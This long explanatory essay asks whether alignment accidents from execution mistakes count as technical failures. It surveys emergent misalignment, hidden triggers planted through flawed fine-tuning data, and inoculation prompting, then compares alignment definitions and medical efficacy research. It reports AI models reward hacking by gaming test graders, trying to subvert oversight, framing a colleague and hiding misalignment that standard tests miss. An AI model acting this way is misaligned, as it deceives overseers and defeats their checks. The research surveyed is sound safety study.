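The amount of flawed data predicts the damage poorly. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the bad examples led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while another 5% led to only 20%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the data, from advice-seeking to coding or the reverse, sharply reduced misalignment.

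### What the standard questions miss

The original experiment used only flawed data. In a real company, an accidental batch of insecure code would be mixed with much more good data, which might dilute its effect.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether dilution prevents misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then repeated the questions with a system prompt requesting answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure code in training. GPT-4o now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when 20% of its data had been insecure code, and 25.0% of the time when 90% had been. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 31.2% and 43.3%. Some misalignment appeared with as little as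 5% insecure code.

Reducing the share of bad data from 90% to 20% would hardly have helped GPT-4o, because the first 20% did nearly all the damage. On a few individual questions, though, misbehavior peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined as the share rose further.

The researchers call this conditional misalignment, because the model misbehaves only when something in the prompt resembles the flawed data. In another experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

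One of the original controls also turned out to be weaker than it had seemed. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, still passed the standard questions. But it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time, so the original conclusion holds up better for GPT-4o, the model Betley and colleagues used.

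Further training on good data removes most of the misalignment but may leave some. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Its misalignment fell almost to zero on the standard questions, but with the Python prompt about one answer in 250 (0.41%) was misaligned. A model without the insecure training gave no misaligned answers. The reduction from further training is large and might be good enough for many uses.

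Other evidence suggests that the repair can be quick but shallow. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), about 40 good examples sharply reduced misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, but the researchers could misalign the repaired model again once they controlled for differences between the datasets. They suggested that both the misalignment and the repair may be brittle, superficial changes in the model's behavior.

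In these experiments, the researchers knew to ask for Python strings because they had put the insecure code in themselves. A developer who doesn't know that bad code got into the data has no reason to try that prompt. The usual test results can look fine after this mistake, as they can after accidental grading of a model's reasoning.

### Training tasks that reward cheating

The flawed data described so far consisted of examples for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its scores instead, so if the grader has a mistake in it, the model can learn something that no person wrote down.

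Suppose an engineer writes a coding task and has a grader run tests on the model's program. If the grader checks only whether the process ended without reporting an error, the model can write a program that exits with a success code before any test runs, and the grader will record a pass. One careless check like this is an ordinary error, and it is enough to allow reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task.

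Training a model on coding tasks with loopholes of this kind can affect much more than the quality of its code. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on tasks from Anthropic's own production training that had such loopholes. To make sure the model found them, they first taught it about the tricks, either through hints in the prompt or through documents written for that purpose and included in its training data. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved on tests unrelated to those tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), this misbehavior included reasoning about undesirable goals, cooperating with malicious actors and trying to subvert oversight, none of which the grader had rewarded.

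MacDiarmid and colleagues explained it much as Betley and colleagues had explained the effect of the insecure code. A model learns in pretraining to associate cheating with bad character, so when it learns to cheat, it also takes on some other bad traits.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, ordinary safety training afterward removed the misalignment on tests that resembled chat conversations, where it was easiest to see. But up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task by itself over many steps.

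### Giving permission in advance

Closing the loopholes works when developers find them all. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which leaves the flawed tasks in place but adds a sentence to the training prompt telling the model that the shortcut is acceptable. The grader still rewards cheating, and the model still learns to do it.

What changes is the context in which the model learns. Without the extra sentence, training increases

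log π(cheat | task)

where π is the probability that the model gives to cheating when it sees the task. With the sentence, training increases

log π(cheat | task, permission)

If a sentence in the training prompt permits the model to cheat, the model learns to do something its instructions allow, which is little evidence of its character, rather than to cheat without permission. The developer then removes the sentence before release, hoping that the habit will mostly disappear with it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), which helped to introduce the method, proposed it for cases where better oversight would be too expensive or infeasible. The paper also found that the prompts that most strongly bring out the bad behavior before training tend to be the best at inoculating against it.

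In Anthropic's study, inoculation reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, and the company said it had begun using the technique to train its Claude models. Inoculation is the clearest case here of a technique that tolerates a mistake, because nobody has to discover which tasks have loopholes.

Attempts to repeat the result outside Anthropic have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most of their models learned to cheat reliably, but wider misalignment appeared inconsistently. When the prompt included hints about the tricks, even the most misaligned models had average misalignment rates of only about 4 to 6% across the tests. The researchers saw no clear benefit from inoculation, and on two of the tests, models trained with inoculation prompts had the worst results.

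That result is only weak evidence against the technique. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on one small model, with one training run per prompt. They also penalized the model for drifting from its starting version, and later runs suggested that this penalty may have reduced the misalignment that inoculation was supposed to prevent.

Jose and Stastny, of Redwood Research, got a clearer answer. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on a version of the problems with every loophole closed. They ran each condition five times and combined ten measures of misbehavior into a score, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a compliance violation to expand its own role. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt became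 more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with one scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

The researchers then tried to build in the same protection beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model's answers seemed to reflect the documents. They favored reward hacking, even under challenge, and approved of the model's own cheating. But after training on the faulty tasks, the model was more misaligned than models that had received no protection, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A developer who had judged the protection by asking the model for its views on reward hacking would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

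If inoculation teaches a model to misbehave only when it has permission, then something that looks like permission may bring the misbehavior back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a system prompt that said it gives such answers. The model behaved well without the prompt, but when they restored it, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written its training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. In another experiment, they inoculated GPT-4.1 against data that teaches a model to adopt Adolf Hitler's persona. When they restored the inoculation prompt, the model claimed to be Hitler nearly every time, compared with 31% of the time for models with no inoculation. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning sometimes had this effect.

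The technique probably works better in the production setting. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it wrote itself, the condition that gave the lower figure for GPT-4.1. Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning during training. When Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that came with reasoning, misalignment under the restored prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. However, it was still only 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers, so the reasoning itself explains just part of the improvement. They also point out that cheating on a coding test is a milder behavior to inoculate against than a Nazi persona.

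*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a way to close this gap. After inoculation, the researchers put the permission back into the prompt and train the model to respond as it would without the permission. If this works, the permission should stop acting as a trigger, but the developer has another step to remember and carry out correctly.

Inoculation also makes cheating easier to learn. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, models learned to cheat fastest when the prompt encouraged it. A company that relies on inoculation would still have to fix its faulty tasks to get a model that writes good code.

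### Comparing the mistakes

| Mistake | Size that did damage | Do ordinary tests reveal it? | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset omitted from Claude Opus 4 | One dataset, which was only part of the cause | Yes, if they include harmful system prompts | Mostly, along with several other changes |
| Harmless data added in fine-tuning | Sometimes 100 examples | Yes, if someone repeats the refusal tests | Partly, by mixing in refusals |
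| Insecure code in the training data | As little as 5% of a mixture | Often not, once other data dilutes it | Almost entirely, with traces in coding contexts |
| Tasks that reward cheating | 103 faulty tasks in the experiment by Jose and Stastny | Agentic tests reveal more than chat tests | Only in part afterward, but inoculation prevents much of it |

The sizes aren't comparable, since nobody can say how many faulty tasks equal one missing dataset. The columns on detection and repair are more useful, and repair depends on detection. A developer that keeps saved copies of a model can undo any of these mistakes by going back to a copy from before the mistake and training again. That takes time and computing power, and it works only if somebody notices the mistake and knows roughly when it happened. Anthropic could restore its missing dataset because the early model's behavior was too bad to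 overlook. If the same omission had caused trouble only in conversations about a narrow topic, such as fishing, the company might have released the model without finding it.

For the same reason, a partial repair can be worse than none. Adding good data after a mistake removes the symptoms that the standard questions detect, and those symptoms may have been the only sign that something was wrong.

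Some features of these experiments exaggerate the danger. Betley and colleagues trained their models only on insecure code, which no company would do by accident. Jose and Stastny used tasks that no model could pass honestly, and their models ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time. Anthropic and the UK institute both told their models about the loopholes in advance. Much of the evidence on hidden triggers comes from models trained to imitate other models' text, which appears to make triggers stronger than training on a model's own answers does.

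Other features make the laboratory look safer than production. Researchers who plant a flaw know what it is, so they can design a test to find it. They also usually study one mistake at a time, in short training runs, while a company may make several mistakes in the same model without knowing about any of them. Golechha and colleagues created such a combination by accident. They meant to teach their models about the loopholes through either documents or hints in the prompt, but a misconfiguration gave some models both. Those runs produced the most extreme misbehavior in the study, although their average rates of misbehavior were not notably higher.

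## Is a failure of execution a technical failure?

A reversed sign, a grader that could read too much and a forgotten dataset were all mistakes in applying a technique. Some researchers would count such mistakes as part of the technical problem of alignment, and others would not. They mostly agree on what happened but disagree about what "technical" should cover, and their answer affects whom a company assigns to respond to an accident.

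### Whose mistakes does alignment allow?

The best-known narrow definition comes from Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2019 experiment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who is trying hard to help. If the assistant buys apples because they think the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property "intent alignment". His example of its absence is an AI that wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

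The definition separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from that of working out what the right thing is. Its defenders add that an AI with good motives and poor judgment will probably cause small problems, while one with bad motives could cause enormous ones. They allow for exceptions, and one is on Christiano's own list of mistakes an aligned assistant can make, which is that it may build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. If an AI assistant had been reorganizing OpenAI's code in 2019, it could have accidentally reversed the sign and trained an unaligned model while remaining aligned itself.

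That example also shows why the definition doesn't excuse execution failures, although it is tempting to cite it for that purpose. The mistakes it allows are the AI's own. If a developer's slip produces an AI that tries to do the wrong thing, the AI is misaligned, and the definition doesn't ask how it got that way. As far as a small language model tries to do anything, GPT-2 spent that night trying to write what its labelers liked least. (Christiano says it becomes hard to talk about alignment at all for systems with very low capabilities.)

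Other accidents fit Christiano's definition awkwardly. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 obeyed system prompts that told them to buy drugs. They did what whoever wrote the prompt wanted but not what Anthropic wanted, so whether they count as aligned depends on which of the two is considered the operator. Accidental grading of a model's reasoning may leave its motives unchanged and only make them harder to read, which the definition doesn't count as a loss of alignment. Christiano limits alignment to making sure AI systems don't want different things than their operators do. He excludes other ways of coping with that risk, such as locking the AI in a very secure box, and monitoring seems to belong among those.

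Anyone who wants to exclude execution failures from the technical problem therefore has to distinguish a method from its application, which is a different distinction from Christiano's. His reasons for defining the problem narrowly may still support separating method from application.

### Ideas and the people who receive them

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2024 that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on how people use it. An AI that obeys its user's intentions will also obey a user who wants help building an unsafe AI. Tools for seeing inside a model help developers understand what they are building, so they build faster and may race harder. Critch told researchers that no field is certain to help humanity, so they can't avoid thinking about corporate ethics or geopolitics by choosing the right one, and have to think through how other people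 will apply their work.

One reader replied that if people cause a disaster with an obedient AI, the right description is "we successfully aligned AI and things went wrong anyway". The reader granted that this depends on how one defines alignment, but defended a definition that permits it. On this view, someone who thinks disaster is much more likely to come from the difficulty of specifying an AI's goals than from an AI obeying the wrong people can sensibly work on obedience without first settling who will use the AI. Another reader compared Critch's point to observing that ball bearings are not perfect spheres, and said that everything is an approximation and what matters is whether it is a good one.

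Critch is mainly concerned with how people use advances that work as intended. In his examples, users get what they asked for, which doesn't happen in an execution failure. He argues that a technique's effects depend on its users, but this doesn't show that a technique is bad if it fails when its users make mistakes. A tool that helps a reckless company understand its models may work extremely well. If every technique depends on its users, as Critch believes, that dependence alone can't be a defect in any particular one. His advice still applies to execution failures, though. A researcher who proposes keeping a model's reasoning away from graders should picture the dozens of engineers who will write the scoring code.

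The reply to Critch doesn't easily apply to the 2019 run either. Nobody could say that the team had aligned the model and things went wrong anyway, because the model was never aligned. The team could say only that it knew how to align the model but failed to do it. The 88% result supports that claim, and knowing how is a real achievement, though a smaller one than aligning the model.

A third commenter considered a person with good intentions who accidentally destroys the world with a powerful, obedient AI. The commenter said the developers have "failed at the technical problem", even though they made the AI obedient. People spend their lives competing in companies and markets, the commenter argued, so they get used to wanting to win and will mostly use a powerful AI to win contests that leave everyone worse off. An adequate AI would have to help them find a way out of these contests.

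This argument sets a demanding standard, because the AI has to make up for its users' faults. It also seems irrelevant to training accidents, since a model can't warn anyone about the code that is training it. But an earlier model could, and a company might reasonably want its current AI to check the training of the next one. The problem is that the argument has no natural limit, since any disaster, including a war or a bad investment, would count as a technical failure if a wiser AI could have talked people out of it.

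*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter, considers technical and human factors together without placing the whole burden of safety on the AI. It draws on system safety, a field that has studied accidents in automated systems for decades, and especially on the work of Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers. The chapter argues that choices about a model or algorithm are not enough to make an AI system safe, because safety emerges from the whole system, including the context of use, the people affected, and the surrounding institutions with their formal and informal rules. This is a good argument for examining all the parts together before an accident, but it is less helpful for deciding which part to change afterward.

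### What the separation is good for

Separating method from application helps people divide the work. Christiano's map of the field, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), has separate branches for making AI aligned, making it competent and coping with its effects on the world. He also divides work on the alignment tax, the extra cost of making an AI aligned compared with building an unaligned one. According to *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, he distinguishes reducing the tax, by finding algorithms that are easier to align, from getting developers to pay it, by persuasion or coordination. Algorithm designers can work on the first while diplomats work on the second.

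Every technique requires some care from the people who apply it. Researchers can reduce how much it requires, and managers, auditors or regulators can try to make sure that a company takes that much care.

The separation also helps in finding a remedy. Fixing the sign error didn't require a new formula for the penalty. A short test could have caught it by computing the finished score for one cheerful passage and one obscene passage and checking which was higher. Calling the accident a flaw in the method would have led researchers to redesign something that worked. The opposite mistake is possible with ordinary fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. Telling a company to be more careful would achieve little, because it has no means of recognizing which examples are dangerous, so someone has to improve the technique.

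A failure of execution can still have a technical remedy, though. The leaks of reasoning into graders were failures of execution by any definition, and OpenAI found its own leaks by building software to look for them. Inoculation prompting, a technical method that tells a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, is useful because people write faulty tasks. A company that thinks execution failures are not a matter for researchers will miss remedies like these.

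The label can also make a problem sound unimportant. A critic objected that Christiano's definition of alignment moved urgent problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AIs, into "competence", which implied that they mattered less. Christiano replied that people could reasonably rank the problems differently. But he conceded that definitions are a bad way to set research priorities, and that he should not have justified excluding those problems by calling them less urgent. Anyone who calls the leaks at Anthropic execution failures should make the same concession, because the label identifies where the mistake was made and doesn't change the damage to a model's monitorability.

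### Why Yudkowsky called the problem technical

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, can seem to take both sides. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he judges alignment by results. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes. He doesn't care what method achieves this, and he doesn't ask for proofs or for an AI with perfect values. When he calls alignment difficult, he means difficult "in practice, using the techniques we actually have". Judged by results, a mistyped character that led to everyone's death would be as complete a failure as a wrong theory.

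In an online discussion in September 2021, someone asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook was mainly due to technical or social difficulties, and he answered that it was technical. The questioner objected that his explanation sounded like a coordination failure, since humanity could in principle agree not to build the dangerous system. Yudkowsky replied that the problem is technical relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination.

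These positions are consistent because they answer different questions. Write f(t, o) for the outcome when organizations o apply technique t. The test of survivors looks only at the value of f and ignores how the two inputs produced it. The answer in 2021 is about which input would have to change. Yudkowsky's view comes to two predictions:

f(today's techniques, any plausible o) = disaster

f(much better techniques, o much like today's) = probably survival

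He illustrates the second prediction with an imaginary textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He thinks people with that book could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months. Someone who accepts both predictions will call the difficulty technical but still judge techniques by what real organizations achieve with them. Someone who thinks better-run companies could succeed with today's techniques will reject the first prediction and call much of the difficulty organizational. *The Problem*, a later statement from MIRI, keeps Yudkowsky's emphasis and predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods.

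Yudkowsky's example of a simple, robust idea comes from the history of neural networks, and it happens to be a good example of error tolerance. Each unit in a network passes its input through an activation function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

During training, corrections travel backward through the layers, and each layer multiplies them by the slope of its activation function. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so after ten layers a correction has shrunk by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, about a million, unless other numbers in the network compensate. The function that replaced it, the ReLU, is max(x, 0), and its slope is exactly 1 for every positive input. Experts could train deep networks with sigmoids if they chose the starting values carefully, but with ReLUs, less careful people could train deep networks too. This improvement came from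 a change in the technique, which now required less skill, so it was a technical advance.

Yudkowsky uses "in practice" in that passage to contrast with provable safety and perfect values, not with flawless execution. In setting out his standard, he doesn't discuss coding slips or lost datasets, and his claim that "we could probably build" an aligned system with the textbook doesn't imply that a careless company could. His standard still covers such errors indirectly, because it requires people to have justifiable cause to believe, beforehand, that a powerful AI will not kill everyone. The bar is low, since he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. A team that sees a one in ten chance of a fatal coding slip could therefore still meet it if the method is otherwise sound, but a team that thinks such a slip more likely than not could not,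 however good its method is.

Yudkowsky also believes that the first attempt with a dangerous enough system has to succeed, because nobody will survive a failure to try again. Companies learned most of what they know about avoiding bugs from bugs they had. OpenAI's team, for example, lost a night's training in 2019, fixed the code and tried again. If Yudkowsky is right, a technique needs to tolerate mistakes that the team has never had the chance to learn from. Error tolerance matters less if developers will get many warnings from failures they survive, because they can then fix more problems through ordinary debugging.

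### Does Carlsmith's definition cover the user's skill?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written one of the more careful definitions of success. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, sets four conditions:

1. Humanity avoids losing control to "rogue" AIs, meaning AIs that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended.
2. Some people gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
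3. Somebody builds superintelligent AI agents.
4. People become able to draw out the main useful abilities of those agents safely.

Unlike Christiano's definition, this one leaves open what role the AI's motives play. Monitoring and restrictions count as part of a solution if they help keep the AI safe and useful.

The condition about control concerns an outcome, so it does not exempt accidents. Carlsmith reserves "loss of control" for the case where rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, so one developer losing control of one system is not yet failure in his sense. But if rogue AIs did become dominant because an engineer had left out a dataset, humanity would have failed on the alignment problem, even if the developer's method was sound in theory. The condition about drawing out abilities concerns what people are able to do, so a written solution that nobody can apply does not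 meet it.

But Carlsmith doesn't require that most developers have the skill. It is enough if some people gain safe access to the benefits, so one developer can "solve" the problem even when rogue AIs from a less careful rival are about to take over. He accepts this, and says that solving the problem in his sense is not enough to keep the world safe even in the near term. He also sets aside stricter standards, such as permanent safety and a method that works for AIs of any power. Whether his definition is met therefore depends on the skill of whoever succeeds, and on everyone else's skill only until that moment. An exceptionally careful laboratory could meet it with a technique that would fail almost anywhere else.

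Someone can also be "able" to do something and still sometimes fail, as a good archer sometimes misses the target. Carlsmith allows for people who could use AI to cure cancer but choose not to, since they still have access to the benefit. He says nothing comparable about people who try and sometimes fail because of their own mistakes. To cover them, the definition would need a number for how often they can fail and still count as able.

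Elsewhere he divides the subject in a way that helps more with ordinary error. Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, distinguishes the "problem profile", the technical facts that nature has settled, from the "competence profile", the range of such problems that civilization could cope with. The overall chance of failure combines them:

P(failure) = Σ P(profile) · P(failure given that profile)

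His list of facts settled by nature includes which errors in a training signal lead to which kinds of misalignment. So he treats the damage from a mistake as technical, even though a person makes the mistake.

The same division works for a single technique. If P(s) is the chance that a developer makes a mistake of size s, and B(s) − B(0) is again the damage it does, the average damage from mistakes is

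Σ P(s) · [B(s) − B(0)]

The organization largely determines P(s), and the technique largely determines B(s). Suppose a company makes a certain mistake in one training run out of ten, and the mistake raises the rate of bad behavior by 20 percentage points. The average damage is then 2 points. The company can bring it down to 1 point by making the mistake half as often, or by using a technique that suffers half as much from it. Asking how much of the 2 points is "really" technical is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length. (Where a single bad run could be fatal, the average is the wrong thing to look at, but the two factors still multiply.)

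However, B(s) is fixed by nature only for a given technique, and people choose the technique. Carlsmith accordingly counts progress in safety methods as part of civilization's competence. A company can stop using a fragile method, even though no one's opinion or effort changes how fragile that method is.

*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) is more explicit about bugs. The essay calls technical alignment solved when AIs follow the intent of their instructions in all situations and people can get faithful reports of their reasoning and actions. It compares this with cryptography, which is "solved" in the sense that a longer key exponentially reduces an attacker's chance of success. Security engineers still have to deal with implementation bugs and the difficulty of defining "secure", and the essay expects similar challenges in AI. Implementation bugs therefore fall outside what it means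 by a solution, but it doesn't treat them as harmless. It presents partial success as a greater concern than total failure, because developers may deploy AIs that seem reliable enough and discover the exceptions too late.

### Unworn seat belts and programs without bugs

Either side of the dispute becomes absurd if taken far enough. If every failure in use counted against a technique, a seat belt that would have held in a crash would count as not working because the driver didn't fasten it. A safety official who wants fewer deaths has good reason to care how many people buckle up, but the official can't learn how strong the webbing is by counting those who don't.

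The unworn belt is also a poor match for most of the accidents described so far, because it corresponds to a company that decides not to use an alignment technique at all. The sign error is more like a belt threaded the wrong way through the buckle. Most people would blame the driver if this happened to one driver in a thousand, but they would start to blame the buckle if it happened to one in three. The mistake is the same in both cases, so the judgment depends on how often ordinary drivers make it as well as on the belt itself.

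Even when a seat belt is fastened correctly, how well it works depends on who is wearing it. In a blog post on AI ethics, the Edinburgh Futures Institute recalls that engineers designed belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body and wrongly assumed that the belts would protect women equally well. Women died at much higher rates as a result. The Institute also cites pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood and often missed dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin during the COVID pandemic. The users did nothing wrong in either case. The devices worked for the people their designers had in mind, but nobody had written down who those people were.

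Some failures in use must count against a technique. Otherwise "write a program without bugs" would be a perfect method for making software safe, since anyone who ended up with an unsafe program would have failed to follow it. The method is useless because it leaves the whole difficulty to the person carrying it out. It also can't be refuted, because the only way to tell whether someone applied it correctly is to see whether it succeeded.

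That suggests a test: "they applied it wrong" is a fair defense only if people had the means to check whether they were applying the technique correctly without waiting to see how the result turned out. The 2019 method passes easily, since anyone could have looked at the sign of the score. Keeping the reasoning away from graders also passes, because developers can check what a grader receives. But they have to check every training environment, and both OpenAI and Anthropic trained models before they had done so. Safety training that survives only if nobody later fine-tunes the model on the wrong harmless data is much closer to the instruction to write no bugs. Developers can't yet reliably identify the wrong data in advance, so they mostly learn that they used it by testing the finished model.

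Both absurdities come from saying that a technique "works" without saying who uses it and under what conditions. Once those are specified, the accidents of 2026 are as easy to judge as the sign error. They are strong evidence against the claim that a company can learn a model's plans by reading its reasoning if it trains the model in many environments and checks none of them. A researcher can reject that claim and still accept the same claim about a company that checks every environment.

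Stating the conditions doesn't make a weak technique any better. A developer can always keep its claim true by adding conditions until no real company meets them. Critch's advice to picture the people who will receive an idea applies here, to honest mistakes as much as to misuse. The conditions have to describe the companies that will train the models, and researchers disagree about how competent those companies will be.

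## How does medicine tell a treatment that fails from one that is badly used?

Patients forget pills and hospitals skip steps, so medical researchers use two measures of how well a treatment works. Efficacy is how well it does under controlled, correct use, and effectiveness is how well it does in everyday use. The paper *Tempering implementation optimism* matches efficacy with the question "can it work?" and effectiveness with "does it work in practice?"

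*The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* traces the modern definitions to a 1986 paper by Brian Flay, who credited Archie Cochrane with drawing the distinction in 1971. Cochrane, however, used "effectiveness" for what Flay called efficacy. In Flay's terms, a treatment must be efficacious (work under good conditions) to be effective (work in ordinary use), but efficacy doesn't guarantee effectiveness. So if a treatment fails in ordinary clinics and nobody has tested it under good conditions, researchers can't tell whether it is useless or people used it badly.

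Medicine reports both efficacy and effectiveness because people need them for different decisions. A chemist deciding whether to keep working on a drug needs to know what it does when patients take it. A health ministry needs to know what will happen when it gives the drug to people who are busy and forgetful. It is a mistake to compare one treatment's efficacy with another's effectiveness. *When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't* argues that people can make this mistake when they accept some treatments on results from controlled trials but require evidence from routine care for others. It would be the same mistake to compare the results one alignment technique gets when its inventors use it with the results another gets inside a company.

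A trial's setting doesn't always determine whether it measures efficacy or effectiveness. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* defines efficacy as the effect in people who received the treatment and effectiveness as the effect in people who were offered it. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* describes a hypothetical trial of an online therapy that recruits ordinary patients from family doctors, but whose analysts treat the people who quit as if they had continued. Although the trial otherwise resembles everyday use, its result estimates the effect the therapy would have if nobody quit.

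### Two pregnancy rates for each contraceptive

Contraception is the clearest case, because researchers publish two failure rates for most methods. The perfect-use rate is the share of women who become pregnant in the first year of using a method consistently and correctly. The typical-use rate also counts women who use it irregularly or wrongly.

Researchers estimate typical-use rates for methods such as the pill and the condom mainly from household surveys, in which women recall which methods they used, for how long, and whether they became pregnant. For perfect use they need studies that record how people used the method. The monthly rate is then

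pregnancies in months of correct use / all months of correct use

The denominator has to leave out the careless months too. Dividing by every month would make the method look better than it is.

The rates below for the implant, pill and condom come from the American handbook *Contraceptive Technology* (2018). Those for withdrawal and the diaphragm come from *Contraception in chronic kidney disease*, a position statement by Italian kidney specialists that draws on the same line of estimates by the demographer James Trussell.

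| Method | Pregnant within a year, perfect use | Pregnant within a year, typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pill | 0.3% | 7% |
| Male condom | 2% | 13% |
| Withdrawal | 4% | 20% |
| Diaphragm | 16% | 17% |

Withdrawal has a quarter of the diaphragm's failure rate under perfect use but a slightly higher rate under typical use, so their ranking depends on which kind of use is measured. The implant, pill and condom keep the same order in both cases, but the gaps between them change greatly. The pill's failure rate is three times the implant's under perfect use and seventy times under typical use.

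The implant's two rates coincide because the user has almost nothing to do. A clinician puts a small rod under the skin of her arm, and it releases a hormone for years. *Preference for Contraceptive Implant Among Women 18–44 years old* states that the gap between the rates is usually wider for methods that depend more on the user.

The gap also suggests where to look for improvement. About 96% of the pill's typical-use rate disappears with correct use, so reminders or longer-lasting supplies could do a lot of good and a stronger pill would do very little. With the diaphragm it is the reverse. Careful users do hardly better than everyone else, and only a better device would help much. (This is rough, because people who never miss a pill may also differ from other users in age or fertility.)

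A typical-use failure rate describes a product together with its users, so it can change while the product stays the same. *Contraceptive implants* cites older American estimates of 9% for the pill and 18% for the condom. *Global Contraceptive Failure Rates*, which uses surveys from countries such as Kenya, Peru and Bangladesh, reports 6 to 9% for the two methods and 0.3% for implants. *Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative* describes a study that gave people several months' supplies for free. It reports 1.6 pregnancies per 100 people in the first year among users of the pill, ring, injection and condom, compared with 1.0 among users of implants and intrauterine devices, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the improvement on the national figures may come from who joined the study, but the support may also have helped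 people use the same pill better.

The typical-use rate leaves out some of what goes wrong in practice. It includes pregnancies that result from missed pills, but not those that happen after women stop taking the pill. About a third of the women who start it have stopped by the end of the year.

### A checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Few dispute that the contraceptive pill works or that people forget to take it. The surgical safety checklist is a harder case because its supporters and critics disagree about whether its failures come from the checklist itself or from how it is used.

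The surgical team goes through the checklist's 19 items aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether antibiotics have been given. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 from after, in eight hospitals from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

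The researchers also recorded whether staff carried out six basic safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% before the checklist to 56.7% afterward. Results improved even though more than two patients in five still missed at least one step, which may mean the checklist tolerates errors, but the figures for single hospitals make the cause less clear. At one hospital, no patient received all six steps in either period, yet complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Correct use of antibiotics rose there from 30% to 96%, which may explain much of the drop. At another, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though 94% of patients received all six steps both before and after. The team briefings may have helped, or people may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues could not rule out that second explanation, though they found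 that having an observer in the operating room did not account for the improvement.

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of the surgical safety checklist. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compares outcomes at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted it, covering more than 100,000 procedures in the three months before adoption and a similar number after. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, and no single hospital had a significant fall in deaths.

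### Did the checklist fail, or did nobody use it?

In an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and a pioneer of patient safety research, thought the checklist had probably failed because it "was not actually used" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*). Hospitals had reported 98% compliance, but he argued that whoever fills in the form will make sure every box is ticked.

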